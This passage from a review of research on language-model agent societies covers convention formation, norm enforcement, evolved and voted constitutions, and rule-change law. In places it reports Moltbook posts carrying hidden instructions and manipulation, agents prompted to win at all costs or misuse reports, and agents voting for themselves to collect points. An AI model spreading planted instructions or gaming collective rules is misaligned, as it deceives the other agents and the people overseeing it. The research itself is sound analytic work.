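### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may not have developed a convention spontaneously. The models' training data probably include research on coordination games, so an agent could recognise the setting and reproduce the known result. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the experiment's description ten times each and asked what it reminded them of. Most could identify a coordination game and the best move after a success, which is to repeat it. Many also predicted that all players would end up with the same choice.

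They also object that the simulation's code contains the naming game's deletion rule, under which a match removes all other words. If so, the program itself makes a later match on the same word more likely, and it is trivial that the model then picks that word.

The original researchers answered both points in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every model answered "one opponent" every time. The advice to repeat a success makes sense with a single partner, but in a population it would hinder agreement, because different pairs match on different letters at first and would each stick to their own. They also argue that an agent following a memorised script would not give way to a committed minority, and that Llama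 3.1 populations would not spontaneously abandon an established letter.

The argument about minorities is weaker than it seems, because an agent that knows the game well also knows that it should match its partner. If its last few partners all played M, switching to M is sensible, so a stubborn minority would succeed even against agents that had memorized the textbook. Collective bias is better evidence for the researchers, because the literature on coordination games gives no reason to expect M to beat Q, or Llama 2 to need far more committed agents than Llama 3.

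According to the reply, the deletion rule is a standard part of the naming game, and the interesting question is how pairs with different words reach agreement across the population. This does not fully answer the complaint. The original article describes agents that see the full list of letters and a record of five meetings, but it describes no step that deletes letters, so it is unclear how the rule affected the language-model agents. Rerunning the experiment without the rule would settle this.

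Knowledge from training could therefore explain why the agents agree, but it does not explain which convention they agree on. The possible influence of training is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to use such agents to study human societies, because the agents may be repeating what researchers have written about people. An operator has less reason to worry, because the agents still converge on a convention even if they learned to do so from texts about conventions.

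### Habits that outlive an agent's memory

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied agents with less memory than those in the naming game, which remembered five meetings. Three agents worked over 100 cycles and began each cycle with no memory of the previous ones. They could send messages and write to a shared store, where letters became garbled over time and the system deleted each entry after about 16 cycles. The prompt told each agent to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue its work. Some groups combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and others had two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent.

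In all ten runs the agents began to name entries after the current cycle, as in "cycle_47_summary". They filed between about 40 and 98 per cent of their text this way. Jones and Hauert think the agents took the idea from the prompt, which gave the cycle number each time. If so, the naming pattern was more a common response to the same cue than a convention that spread between agents.

The groups of agents developed three habits for using the store. In four runs, they kept adding to a few large entries, and much of that text had decayed by the time any agent read it. In four others, they wrote new entries from a template each cycle and read them in the next. In the remaining two, they created hundreds of descriptive names and often never opened the entries, so the list of names itself served as a memory. The mix of models did not determine which habit a group developed. Of the five groups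 that included Claude, one added to large entries, three used templates and one used the list of names.

These groups had the same models and the same prompt, so the difference probably came from their early history, as it did for "short" and "quick". Jones and Hauert also report that themes lasted longer than any single record in the store, because agents kept reading and rewriting them. Emptying the store halfway through a run would help test whether history explains the themes. If the same ones came back, the models' training would be the more likely source.

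Habits could persist on the shared processor in a similar way. If the agents leave notes for one another in a common log, a company that replaces its agent will not remove the old habits, because the new agent will read about them when it starts. However, none of these habits required an agent to give anything up for the others.

### Why a costly norm needs more than imitation

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied norms in a simulation he published in 1986. Each of its twenty agents could break a norm, which gained the offender 3 points and took 1 from each of the others. An agent that saw the offence could punish it, in which case the offender lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Successful agents left more copies of themselves in the next generation, and copying sometimes introduced random changes.

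Punishment would have deterred offenders, but the agent that punished lost 2 points while everybody else got the benefit. Agents that left punishment to others did better, so punishment became rare and the norm tended to collapse.

Axelrod then added a "metanorm", which let agents also punish those who had seen an offence and done nothing, with the same losses for each side. An agent that let an offence pass now saved 2 points but risked losing 9, so punishing was the better choice whenever the chance of being caught was above about 22 per cent. The norm survived in all five of Axelrod's runs, but in 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reported that they could get the opposite result by running the model for longer or slightly changing its settings.

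No similar problem arises with the word "short". If an agent uses a different word, its meetings with other agents fail at once, so nobody has to spend effort punishing it.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested language-model agents on a costly norm. Ten agents fish in a lake that holds at most 300 fish. An agent chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches α*eR* fish, where *R* is the number in the lake and α measures how efficient fishing is. If *R*<sup>+</sup> fish are left afterwards, the next round starts with

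*R*<sup>+</sup> + *rR*<sup>+</sup>(1 − *R*<sup>+</sup>/300).

The growth rate *r* is 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. The fish population grows fastest when 150 fish are left, adding 15 fish per round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent. Agents must eat a fixed amount each round. A run ends when the first agent starves or the lake is nearly empty, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

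The agents did not know these formulas. They saw one another's efforts and total payoffs, and could deduct 10 points from an agent whose conduct they disapproved of. At the end of each round they revised their personal strategies, proposed rules for the community and voted on the proposals.

In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested altruistic and selfish agents in each of the two environments. Altruistic agents began with an instruction such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents with one such as "Take as much as you can before others do". The experiment also included mixed groups. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each condition.

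In the harsh environment, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic, and the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their attitude. The differences between models were modest here, and only Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o differed clearly from each other. In the rich environment, DeepSeek R1 often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than every other model, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted around 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better with a selfish start, because the altruistic groups' norm of restraint was sometimes so strict that they caught too little and starved.

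In these runs the agents voted on the community's rule, so forming the norm involved a decision. Gupta and colleagues also ran versions without the vote, without information about how others were doing, and without either, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B.

| Version | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote and learning from others | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Learning from others only | 17.56 |
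| Neither | 16.22 |

The first figure follows from the overall average of 20.98, if all four versions had the same number of runs.

Learning from others is the only route in this experiment by which a costly norm could spread without a decision, and it added just 1.3 rounds. Gupta and colleagues compared the groups that only learned from others, and the groups with neither route, with the average of all four versions. They report no comparison between the two, so it is unclear whether the gain was more than chance. They suggest the result was poor because agents may imitate short-term winners. While fish are still plentiful, the agent that takes the most looks the most successful, so others have reason to follow it.

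The vote helped much more, especially in groups that started out selfish. With a vote and no information about others, those groups survived 38.2 rounds on average. The vote did not help every model. With only a vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

Two features of the study limit its evidence about costly norms. The article describes punishment as costly for the punisher but lists that cost as zero in its settings. If the language-model agents played under that setting, they never faced the problem that made Axelrod's norm collapse. The data-leakage objection also applies because, although Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs so that models could not just recall a known solution, a story about villagers who share a lake is close to the standard textbook example of an overused resource.

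### Agents on an open platform

Outside the laboratory, the most studied case is Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises Manik and Wang's study of 39,026 posts. About 18 per cent of the posts contained language urging others to act, but toxic replies were rare, which suggested to Manik and Wang that the agents were regulating one another. The paper also summarises Riegler and Gautam's study of 19,802 posts, which found widespread hostility to humans, coordinated bot networks and attempts at manipulation. The two sets of findings are hard to reconcile, though one concerns replies and the other the platform as a whole.

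A low rate of toxic replies would not show that a norm had formed, because the agents' owners may have told them to be polite. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that human-written files define a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People also got around Moltbook's checks that users were agents, and used the platform to spread spam and hidden instructions.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the rules for one cautious agent, which must avoid strong opinions, disengage when another agent challenges it, and ignore instructions in other agents' posts. If many owners write similar rules, the platform will look well regulated even if no agent has influenced another. Similarly, if four agents on the shared processor all leave gaps after long jobs, they may have learned to do so from one another, or four programmers may have independently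 written them that way.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by when they post. An agent left to itself follows a schedule set in its files, and may post every four or six hours. If a person tells it to post right away, the post falls outside that schedule. Irregular timing can therefore identify posts that a human probably prompted at that moment, but an agent that posts on schedule may still be following rules its owner wrote the week before. Regular timing cannot show that an agent learned a norm from other agents.

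To test whether others' reactions change an agent's conduct, a researcher would have to keep the agent's files fixed and compare its conduct before and after those reactions. Agents on the Moltbook platform have a file that carries information from one session to the next. Comparing an agent that keeps this file with a copy that loses it after every session would show how much of the agent's conduct it had picked up on the platform.

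## Rules written by language-model agents and rules found by search

Language-model agents can also write down their rules and adopt them by vote. The system pauses every few turns, each agent may propose an amendment, and all the agents vote on each proposal. Alternatively, an outside program can search for good rules before the system starts. It prompts a language model to alter a constitution, simulates a group of agents under each version, and keeps the versions that score best.

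The four companies' agents might vote each morning on changes to the shared processor's queue. An operator might instead search for better rules overnight on a simulated copy of the processor. Voting lets the agents use what they learned that day. The search can try dozens of bad rules without delaying anyone's jobs, but it improves only the score the operator chose.

### Searching for a constitution

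*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* tested such a search in a simulation where six agents move around a 6-by-6 grid and see only the squares next to them. Three agents need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Agents can message, steal from or attack one another, and an attack may kill. Every 10 turns an overseer removes the agent that has delivered the least, so at most two are left after 40 turns. An agent can therefore avoid removal by working harder or by harming a rival.

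The search tries to raise a stability score,

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*),

where *P* is the average share of the two projects completed, *V* is the share of agents still alive, and *C* is the number of attacks and thefts divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1. Since *V* cannot exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6. A group with two survivors and no conflict scores 0.1 even if it builds nothing.

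The search works as follows:

1. It starts from hostile rules that tell agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put themselves first.
2. A language model reads a constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and writes a new version.
3. Six agents play the game twice under the new version, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program keeps the best versions, along with some that differ in complexity, so that it doesn't spend all its effort on one idea.
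5. It repeats these steps for 30 rounds in three separate populations of ten constitutions. Every five rounds, it copies the best fifth of each population into the next one.

One search takes about 180 simulations and costs 50 to 100 dollars. The agents and the model that rewrites the rules are both GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Constitution | Productivity | Conflict | Share of actions spent on messages and gifts | Score |
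|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rules | 26% | 100% | 10.2% | 0.000 |
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 30% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written in one attempt by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The last three constitutions left the same number of survivors, so almost all of the difference between them comes from productivity. The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The top one, "Deposit First", requires agents to immediately deliver anything they are carrying that their team needs. Under the general principles, agents carrying wood often stopped to announce their plans.

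The comparison with Claude favors the search, which tried about 90 constitutions while Claude had one attempt and no feedback. The researchers write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print leaves out the scoring formula. The prompt also limits each agent to carrying one resource at a time, while the appendix sets no limit. Giving Claude the formula and the same number of attempts would show how much the evolutionary method adds.

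The productivity figures also do not fit the game as described. With one agent removed every 10 turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. If each gathers one unit per turn, as the appendix specifies, the group can collect at most 180 of the 300 units it needs, or 60 per cent, yet the winning constitution reached 91 per cent. The simulation must have differed from its description, perhaps by letting agents gather several units at once. The ranking of the constitutions may still hold, but another team could not reproduce these scores from the article alone.

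It is also unclear whether separate populations help. Two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530, and three searches with a single population reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The three-population searches also tried up to three times as many constitutions, which might explain their better results.

### A vote compared with a search

*Internal vs. External*, by three of the same researchers, compared voting with search in three settings, again with six agents that all ran on GPT-OSS-120B:

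- The gridworld is the same kind of game, but lasts 80 turns.
- In the public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens per round for 40 rounds and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. An agent may also pay one token to take three from another agent.
- In the trading game, each agent has its own stock of goods and a private goal, and swaps goods with one partner at a time.

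Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one and voted on amendments every 10 turns. Each agent could propose up to two amendments, and an amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against it. The remaining groups followed a constitution found by the search, which they could not change. Each type of group played each game ten times.

| Game | No constitution | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
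|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly beat the voted rules in the gridworld and the public goods game. The voted rules beat having no constitution in the public goods game, but the difference in the gridworld could be due to chance. In trading, none of the differences was statistically significant. The trading score counts every rejected offer as conflict, so a trader that turns down a bad deal worsens its group's score.

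The researchers call the voting procedure "deliberation", but they switched off the debate phase, so agents only proposed amendments and voted on them. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether agents can reach better rules by debating.

The search also had 30 rounds to improve its rules in simulation before the test began, while the voters had to write theirs during the game. In the 40-turn games they voted four times. If those votes came at turns 10, 20, 30 and 40, the voters spent a quarter of the game without rules and adopted the last amendments too late to use them. In a fairer test, voters would write rules in practice games, then start a new game with the finished constitution.

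The gridworld result may not independently confirm the earlier study. Its evolved constitution has the same seven rules, in the same order, as the one published in February. The February search began with hostile rules, whereas the later article describes a search that began with no rules. Two separate searches are unlikely to have produced the same list.

### The missing punishment rule

The constitution the search found for the public goods game has three rules. Agents must contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they will do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who gave less in the previous round. No agent may spend more than one token per round on punishment.

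In 30 voting runs, no agent proposed a rule of costly punishment. The researchers attribute this to the structure of self-government, in which a group is reluctant to punish its own members. Their evidence is weak because only the ten public goods runs offered an action for punishing others at a fee. Agents in the gridworld could have proposed attacking thieves, but traders had no comparable action.

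The voters were also willing to adopt penalties. In 29 of the 30 runs, their final rules included one, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. Nothing in the simulation enforced these penalties, just as nothing enforced the "automatic" minimum contribution described earlier. The voters may have misunderstood who enforces the rules. The researchers could test this by telling them that a penalty has no effect unless an agent carries it out.

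The search's instructions for evaluating constitutions gave it a hint by asking whether the rules helped resist free-riding and used punishment strategically. The standard text inviting voters to propose amendments mentioned neither. The researchers write that evolution "reliably discovers" punishment, but they report only one evolved constitution for this game.

The punishment rule deters a single free-rider. If five agents contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 12.5 from the pool and keeps its own 10. Five punishment tokens then take away 15, leaving it with 7.5, half of the 15 it would earn by contributing. With two free-riders, each earns 20 before punishment. The four contributors have only four punishment tokens, and if they split these equally, each free-rider loses 6 and keeps 14. If one free-rider instead contributed everything and spent a token punishing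 the other, it would end with 11.5. Two companies that broke the rule together could therefore each earn more than they would by complying alone.

### When cooperation stops paying

The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules. At 1.5, if six agents each contribute 10 tokens, the pool of 60 grows to 90 and each agent receives 15. At 0.75, the pool shrinks to 45 and each agent receives 7.5. An agent that cares only about its own income should contribute nothing at either multiplier, but at 0.75 contributing also makes the whole group poorer.

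At a multiplier of 0.75, the evolved rules scored 0.477, below both the voted rules (0.536) and no constitution (0.513). The researchers conclude that voters, who could see the multiplier, wrote rules that suited it. Their productivity measure bears on this conclusion. It divides the agents' average wealth by what full contribution would have earned, which is 15 tokens per round at the higher multiplier and 7.5 at the lower. The same wealth therefore gives twice the productivity at 0.75, which is why the evolved rules' score hardly changed when the agents' wealth halved.

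Comparisons at the same multiplier are still valid, so the reversal is real, but the published figures don't support the explanation. The appendix reports no conflict (tokens spent on punishment, in this game) in the public goods runs, yet many of the scores are slightly lower than the formula gives for zero conflict. The shortfall shows roughly how much the agents punished one another, and their remaining wealth then shows how much they contributed. The table below gives the published scores, and its last three columns are calculated from the results of the individual runs.

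| Multiplier | Constitution | Score | Average wealth | Tokens contributed | Tokens spent on punishment per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.332 | 284 | 14% | 55 |
| 1.5 | By vote | 0.380 | 338 | 34% | 20 |
| 1.5 | By search | 0.470 | 444 | 97% | 3 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 251 | 1% | 72 |
| 0.75 | By vote | 0.536 | 263 | 35% | 16 |
| 0.75 | By search | 0.477 | 226 | 98% | 1 |

A third set of runs, with a multiplier of 1, provides a check on this method. Contributions there do not change the group's total wealth, so agents that never punish should average 300 tokens. Groups with no constitution averaged 261. Their scores imply that they spent about 58 tokens on punishment, each of which destroyed four tokens of wealth. That accounts for almost all of the 39-token shortfall per agent.

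On these figures, the voters did not adapt their contributions. They put in about a third of their tokens whether this created wealth or destroyed it. Only the agents with no constitution adapted, cutting their contributions from 14 per cent to almost nothing. At 0.75, the voters finished ahead of the groups with no constitution by punishing less, and ahead of the groups with evolved rules by contributing less. Their lead over the groups with no constitution is also uncertain, because it would not be statistically significant after a correction for the researchers' 18 comparisons.

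The agents with evolved rules almost never punished anyone. They contributed because the constitution required it, and kept contributing when it cost them money. This obedience is convenient when one developer controls all the agents. But a company on the shared processor could tell its own agent to ignore the rule, and this experiment does not show what would happen then.

It also does not show whether agents can revise outdated rules. The multiplier stayed the same throughout each run, so no group had to notice a change and respond to it.

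### How agents vote on each other's proposals

An agent's vote can depend on what it gains by winning. Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied this in *NomicLaw* with a procedure loosely based on Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. Agents read about a legal problem, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a law, justifies it, and votes for one proposal, possibly its own. The agent whose proposal wins gets 10 points. If the vote is tied, each agent gets 5.

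Hota and Jokinen tested ten open models on four legal problems. Some groups had five copies of the same model, and others had ten agents that each used a different one. Agents voted for themselves more often in the groups of copies. Llama 2 did so in 87 per cent of rounds and Qwen 3 in 74 per cent, while no model exceeded 44 per cent in the mixed groups.

Hota and Jokinen take this as evidence that diversity makes agents less self-centred, but the points may also have encouraged agents to vote for themselves. When all five do so, the tie earns them 25 points in total, while a clear winner earns the group only 10. An agent that understood this would have good reason to support its own proposal, and a group that wanted to pass laws would need a different reward.

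Group size accounts for some of the other differences. Hota and Jokinen report that the network of votes was denser among copies of the same model, at 0.25 compared with 0.11. Each agent casts one vote, so the density is one divided by the number of other agents, which is 1/4 in a group of five and 1/9 in a group of ten. They also found that weak models won more often among copies. But when all five agents use the same model, their average win rate cannot exceed 20 per cent, and it measures only how often the group avoids a tie.

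The figures on returned votes are more informative. In groups made up of copies of one model, agents voted for someone who had supported them in the previous round at 45 per cent of opportunities, compared with 16 per cent in mixed groups. Random voting would give about 20 and 10 per cent, respectively. Hota and Jokinen interpret this as reciprocity, though two copies of a model may support each other because they write similar laws and like them. Hiding who wrote each law would help separate these explanations, because agents that still returned votes at the same rate could not be doing so as a favour.

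In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. The study did not measure whether the winning laws were better. Even if the four companies gave their agents equal votes, the company with the most persuasive model might win most of the disputes about the queue.

In NomicLaw, the winning law did not bind anyone in the next round, and agents could not amend it or change how they voted. The results are therefore evidence about how language models choose among drafts, but not about how they govern themselves.

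### Teams that revise their roles and rules

In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) studied teams that can change their members' jobs as well as their rules. Their AGORA framework, which is unrelated to the Agora protocol, gives each team a chair, several specialists and a written constitution. The teams answer questions that require web searches, work on large codebases, or do calculations from documents. After each batch of tasks, the agents update their own instructions or memories. The team can then add or remove roles, rewrite its members' prompts and amend the constitution.

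The experiment compared four ways of deciding on team changes:

| Structure | Who can propose changes | Who decides | Who is chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every agent | Nobody; the team keeps all proposals | The original chair |
| Collaboration | Every agent | Teammates; a proposal fails if more oppose it than support it | The original chair |
| Conformity | The chair | The chair alone | The original chair |
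| Competition | The chair | The chair, after hearing teammates' objections | The agent with the highest score |

In all four, a team can make at most two changes to its roles and two sets of other edits per round. In early trials without this limit, some teams of six grew to as many as 17 roles.

A revision must also pass a held-out check, in which the old and revised teams attempt the same 20 problems, none of which the team has trained on. If the old team solves 10, the program reverses the changes only when the revised team solves 8 or fewer. Hwang and colleagues chose a lenient threshold because running the same team twice changed the result on about a third of the problems.

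With only 20 problems, the check makes many mistakes. Suppose the old team solves 10 of them. If the revision makes no real difference, the revised team will still solve 8 or fewer about 25 per cent of the time, and the check will reverse a harmless change. If the revision lowers the true success rate from 50 to 40 per cent, it will still pass about 40 per cent of the time. With 100 problems and the same statistical rule, only about 9 per cent of such harmful changes would pass. The check also cannot protect the weakest teams, because a team that solves none or one of the 20 problems cannot fall far enough to trigger a reversal.

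Revising the team without any decision structure rarely helped. Hwang and colleagues tested 27 combinations of task, team and method of individual learning, and in 23 of them the score rose by at most 4.3 percentage points or fell. The best of the other three structures did better than no structure in 24 of the 27. If all four were equally good, the best of three would still beat the fourth in about 20. Seven of the differences were statistically significant when compared task by task. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that even this count is optimistic, since they picked the best structure after seeing the results. They also ran each revision process only once.

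The largest gain seems to have come from a change of chair. One team that searched the web began with a weak model as chair and a stronger one doing the searches. It answered 48.3 per cent of questions correctly before any revision and 51.7 per cent after revision with no structure. Under competition, the stronger agent became chair and did most of the work itself, and the score rose to 74.2 per cent. With a different method of individual learning, the weak agent remained chair under competition, and the team scored only 50.8 per cent. The change of chair followed automatically from the agents' scores and took effect after the held-out check, so the check did not test it.

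In another team, which worked on computer code, the chair amended the constitution so that the planner would write the code itself, and removed the developer who had been doing so. The team's success rate was 63.0 per cent before any revision, 76.8 per cent after revision with no structure, and 87.2 per cent under this chair. The planner had also learned new skills during the revisions. Because the check keeps or reverses all team changes together, researchers can't tell from these scores how much the amendment contributed. To find out, they could test the original team under the new constitution with the developer, then under the old constitution without the developer.

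Choosing the top scorer as chair can also go wrong. In a web-search team where every agent used the stronger model, the agent that handled files became chair because it had succeeded at the only task it took part in. The team scored 51.7 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent with no structure. Requiring a minimum number of tasks before an agent can become chair would prevent this mistake.

All these agents worked for the same owner and shared a measure of success, which the four companies do not. Whoever designed a held-out check for the shared processor would have to decide whether a shorter average wait justifies a longer wait for one company, and the companies disagree about that.

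### Evolved rules that agents may amend

*Internal vs. External* proposes combining the two procedures, with search producing the first constitution and the agents amending it as conditions change, but does not test this. The AGORA framework comes close to this combination because its teams revise rules they did not write, but people wrote the original rules, and the rewards for cooperating did not change.

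The public goods game shows roughly what combining the two methods could achieve. If agents started with the evolved rule of full contribution at a multiplier of 0.75 and never amended it, they would average 225 tokens. If they repealed it after 10 turns and then kept all their tokens, they would average 275, more than the 263 averaged by groups that wrote their own rules. If they waited until turn 20, they would average only 254. The combination beats self-written rules only if the agents notice the problem quickly, and they may not, since the voters in the experiment contributed about as much at 0.75 as at 1.5.

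Allowing amendments could also make good rules worse. At a multiplier of 1.5, full contribution gives an average of 450 tokens. If the agents weakened the rule after 10 turns and contributed only a third from then on, as the voters typically did, the average would fall to about 384. An operator that expects stable conditions may reasonably prefer to keep the evolved rules fixed.

Another option is to search for rules under a range of conditions. A rule requiring agents to contribute 10 tokens when the multiplier is above 1, and nothing when it is below, would suit both versions of the game. The search would not have favored such a rule because it simulated only one multiplier. Conditional rules can cover changes that the operator foresees, so the operator would need to amend the rules only for unforeseen changes.

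A held-out check could stop agents from adopting harmful amendments if it uses current conditions. A check at the old multiplier of 1.5 would reject the repeal of full contribution, even though the agents needed the repeal at 0.75. Similarly, if the operator of the shared processor tests a new queueing rule on last month's jobs, the test may favour the rule that suited last month's demand.

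## How changing rules are applied, disputed and enforced

A rule can pass a vote or a held-out check and still cause trouble when somebody has to apply it. Suppose the four companies have a rule that no job may run for more than an hour before noon. On Tuesday evening, their agents vote to replace it with "share the morning fairly", starting at 8:00 a.m. on Wednesday. Company D's agent had already booked a 45-minute job, which it runs on Wednesday from 9:00 to 9:45 a.m. Company A's agent reports it for taking too much of the morning.

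To decide the case, somebody has to establish what happened, which rule applied and what that rule means. D should get a chance to answer, and if it loses, it faces a sanction and may want to appeal. A rule change can disrupt each of these steps, starting with the evidence. The old rule concerned only the length of a job, so the log may record when each job started and ended but not who else was waiting. Nobody can judge fairness without knowing who was waiting, so the companies needed to change the log when they changed the rule.

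### Which version applies

D booked the job under the old rule and ran it under the new one. If the companies amend the rule again on Thursday and hear the case on Friday, a third version will be in force by then.

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), handle retroactive rule changes with two timelines. One records when each rule is in force, and the other records successive versions of the whole rulebook. An adjudicator can then check which rule governed 9 a.m. on Wednesday under both Wednesday's rulebook and Friday's. The answers differ if the companies changed that rule retroactively in between.

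An invented tax law from Governatori and Rotolo shows why the choice matters. From 1 January, people who earn more than 100,000 dollars pay a top rate of 50 per cent. On 15 February, the legislature cuts the rate to 30 per cent. An employee who files a return on 20 January faces the higher rate but would face the lower one by filing after 15 February, so taxpayers have a reason to wait. Similarly, if D expected a milder rule, it would try to delay its hearing, and A would try to hurry it.

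The simplest remedy is for each amendment to state which date counts. The date of the act is usually the best choice, because the agent could have known the rule in force then. The companies could also exempt jobs booked before the vote. The log should store the current rule's version number and the version each agent had received with every action, since D's agent may still have had Tuesday's text in its prompt.

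### Repeal and annulment

Lawyers distinguish between repealing a rule, which usually ends it from now on, and annulling it, which also cancels its past effects. Suppose an agent whose job overruns owes ten minutes of processor time to every agent that was waiting. D overruns on Monday while three agents wait, so it owes 30 minutes. On Tuesday the companies get rid of the rule. If they repeal it, D still owes the 30 minutes but will owe nothing for later overruns. If they annul it, D owes nothing, and if it has already given the time, it can ask for it back.

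Other rules may depend on the debt. Suppose an agent that owes time and has had a warning loses its vote, and an agent without a vote goes to the back of the queue. A separate rule also sends agents with unpaid fees to the back. D has had a warning and has unpaid fees. The table adapts an example from Governatori and Rotolo.

| D's position | After repeal of the overrun rule | After annulment |
|---|---|---|
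| Owes 30 minutes | Yes | No |
| Has lost its vote | Yes | No |
| Is at the back of the queue | Yes | Yes, because of the unpaid fees |

To annul a rule properly, the system has to record why each consequence holds. Otherwise it could cancel only the debt, which would leave D without a vote for no valid reason, or cancel everything the debt had led to, which would move D up the queue despite its unpaid fees.

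Governatori and Rotolo first tried standard belief revision methods, which do not represent time, and concluded that they could only partly represent repeal and annulment. Rotolo softened this conclusion in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (2010), finding that such methods capture significant aspects of both under some restrictions.

Some changes fall between the two. In another of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, a rule from 2006 classifies anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and needy people can live in council housing for free. In 2007 the legislature removes that rule retroactively, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Lawyers may want someone with an income of 4,000 euros to keep the home but not to use the old classification to get medical aid. The same problem would arise if agents had earned "trusted"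 status under an old rule and the companies later attached new privileges to it. The amendment should state which effects of the old rule survive.

### Whether the rule really changed

D could also argue that Tuesday's vote was invalid. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) formalises the rules that determine when an act, such as a government's vote, counts as a legal rule change. It is hard to determine whether an act counts because one rule change can alter the conditions for others.

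Artikis's procedure could produce this kind of problem, because a sanctioned agent loses its vote. Suppose the new rule passed by two votes to one while D was suspended, and D would have voted against it. If an appeal later annuls D's suspension, the vote should arguably have been a tie. But annulling the new rule would also undo every case decided under it. The companies could avoid this by settling appeals about voting rights before each vote, or by agreeing that a successful appeal restores only future votes.

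An amendment can also conflict with an older rule that was never repealed. For example, an older rule might let maintenance jobs run for up to two hours at any time, and D's job was maintenance. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) lists three major legal principles for such conflicts, and two apply here. One is that a later rule prevails over an earlier one, which favours A. The other is that a specific rule prevails over a general one, which favours D. The companies could have prevented the dispute by stating which rule takes priority. Without such a statement, even an agent that cannot change the rules can influence the outcome by arguing about which one applies.

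### Who decides what "fairly" means

Suppose that between 9.00 and 10.00, company A had 10 minutes of work waiting, company B had 20 and company D had 90, making 120 minutes of work for 60 minutes of processor time, and D took 45 of those 60 minutes. If the adjudicator divides the hour in proportion to need, D is entitled to 60 × 90/120 = 45 minutes, so it took its exact share. If the adjudicator starts from equal shares of 20 minutes and gives D the 10 minutes A doesn't need, D is entitled to 30 minutes, so it took 15 too many.

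The adjudicator has to choose the formula for the word the companies voted for. If the adjudicator is a language model, whoever selects the model and writes its instructions makes much of that choice. Replacing the model with a newer one could change the rule without a vote by the companies.

Written constitutions for agents contain many vague words. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, the constitution that Claude wrote tells agents to "communicate and share with teammates", but the published summary of the rule gives no amounts. The hostile constitution tells agents to delay delivering resources "to maintain leverage", with no limit on the delay. These agents only had to follow the rules, but an adjudicator would have to decide how little sharing counts as a breach.

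In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) provide some evidence on whether models agree about breaches. They used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each agent in their simulations had broken a norm, then compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, depending on the environment, and GPT-5 mini tended to flag fewer violations.

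Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two judges who each flagged half the agents at random would agree half the time. Both models come from OpenAI, and models from other developers might agree less. The overall figures combine norms that range from a specific ban on advertisements that link to broken pages to a vague instruction to "strive to provide useful, relevant, and contextually appropriate responses". To measure how vagueness affects agreement, researchers could give several models the same log twice, once with the rule "share fairly" and once with a limit of 30 minutes.

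### When agents report each other

Most of Ye and Steinhardt's study concerns who detects violations and what happens next. Their agents monitor one another in three competitive environments:

- Marketing agents post advertisements, and 64 simulated users each vote for a favourite.
- Pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- Fishing agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 per round.

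The norms came from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Each group had equal numbers of good and bad agents. Some of the bad agents ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Others had prompts with instructions to win at all costs, and stronger versions of these prompts hinted at or ordered the misuse of reports. Each setting had eight runs of up to 15 rounds.

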